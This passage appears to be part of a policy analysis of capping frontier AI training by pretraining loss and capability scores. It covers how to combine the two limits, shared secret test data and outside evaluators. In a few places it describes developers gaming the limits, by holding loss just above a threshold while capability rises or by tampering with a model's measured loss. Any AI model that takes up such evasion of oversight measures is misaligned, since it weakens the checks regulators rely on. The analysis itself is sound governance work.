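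Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much AI progress depends on pretraining loss. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on loss would hold back the most dangerous kind of progress even if other kinds continued. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is too important for loss to serve as the main limit. More evidence could narrow this disagreement. The case for a limit on loss gets stronger if reinforcement learning soon runs into diminishing returns, as Ord expects, and weaker if a company greatly improves an AI that does research without training a new base model.

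Anthropic's preference for several measures creates a different problem, because several measures don't produce a decision until someone says how to combine them. Suppose developers set one limit at a loss of 0.70 and another at a capability score of 180, and consider three possible models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Stop only if both limits are passed | Stop if either limit is passed |
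|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model, little later training | 0.69 | 172 | Continue | Stop |
| Older base model, heavy reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 181 | Continue | Stop |
| New base model, heavy reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 181 | Stop | Stop |

The "both" rule encourages the substitution that worries Kaplan, since a developer could keep its loss just above 0.70 while raising the capability score indefinitely. The "either" rule prevents this but will cause more false alarms, as it does with any set of indicators. However, a developer can end a pause in training quickly if outsiders agree that the alarm was false.

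The two limits could also apply at different stages instead of being merged. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, so the loss limit could determine whether a developer may continue a large run. Capability test results could determine whether the developer may continue reinforcement learning or start using the model for its own research. The measures that Anthropic published in September could be a third check. For instance, if AI led more than half of a company's research, the company would need an outside review before it trained a stronger model. Each check would need its own threshold, so the companies would have to negotiate three numbers instead of one.

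### What a shared test and outside evaluators could settle

Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data. Measuring loss per character on that data would remove the differences in tokenizers and text that make today's figures incomparable. The evaluator would have to keep the data secret and replace it regularly, because a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss. The data would also need to include many kinds of text. A company that trains mostly on code will do better on code than one that trains mostly on books, so the mixture could determine which company reaches the limit first, much as the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking in an index.

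Outside evaluators could confirm that a company had submitted its strongest base model, look for attempts to raise the model's loss, and report only whether the model had passed the limit. Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated before publishing its figures because they show competitors where it stands. A yes-or-no result would reveal much less. If the evaluators announced each result publicly, every company would also know that the others had seen the result.

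Even with a shared test, the companies would still have to agree on where to set the limit. They don't know which of them is closest to 0.70 on common data, so each might fear signing an agreement that stops it first. Running the test before the negotiation would remove that uncertainty, but it would also give the leading company a reason to ask for a lower limit. The companies could instead agree on a rule before running the test, such as setting the limit 0.05 below the best loss measured. If the 2026 pace continued, the leading company would reach that limit in about four months. To avoid a pause, it would have to develop a better way of monitoring its models by then.
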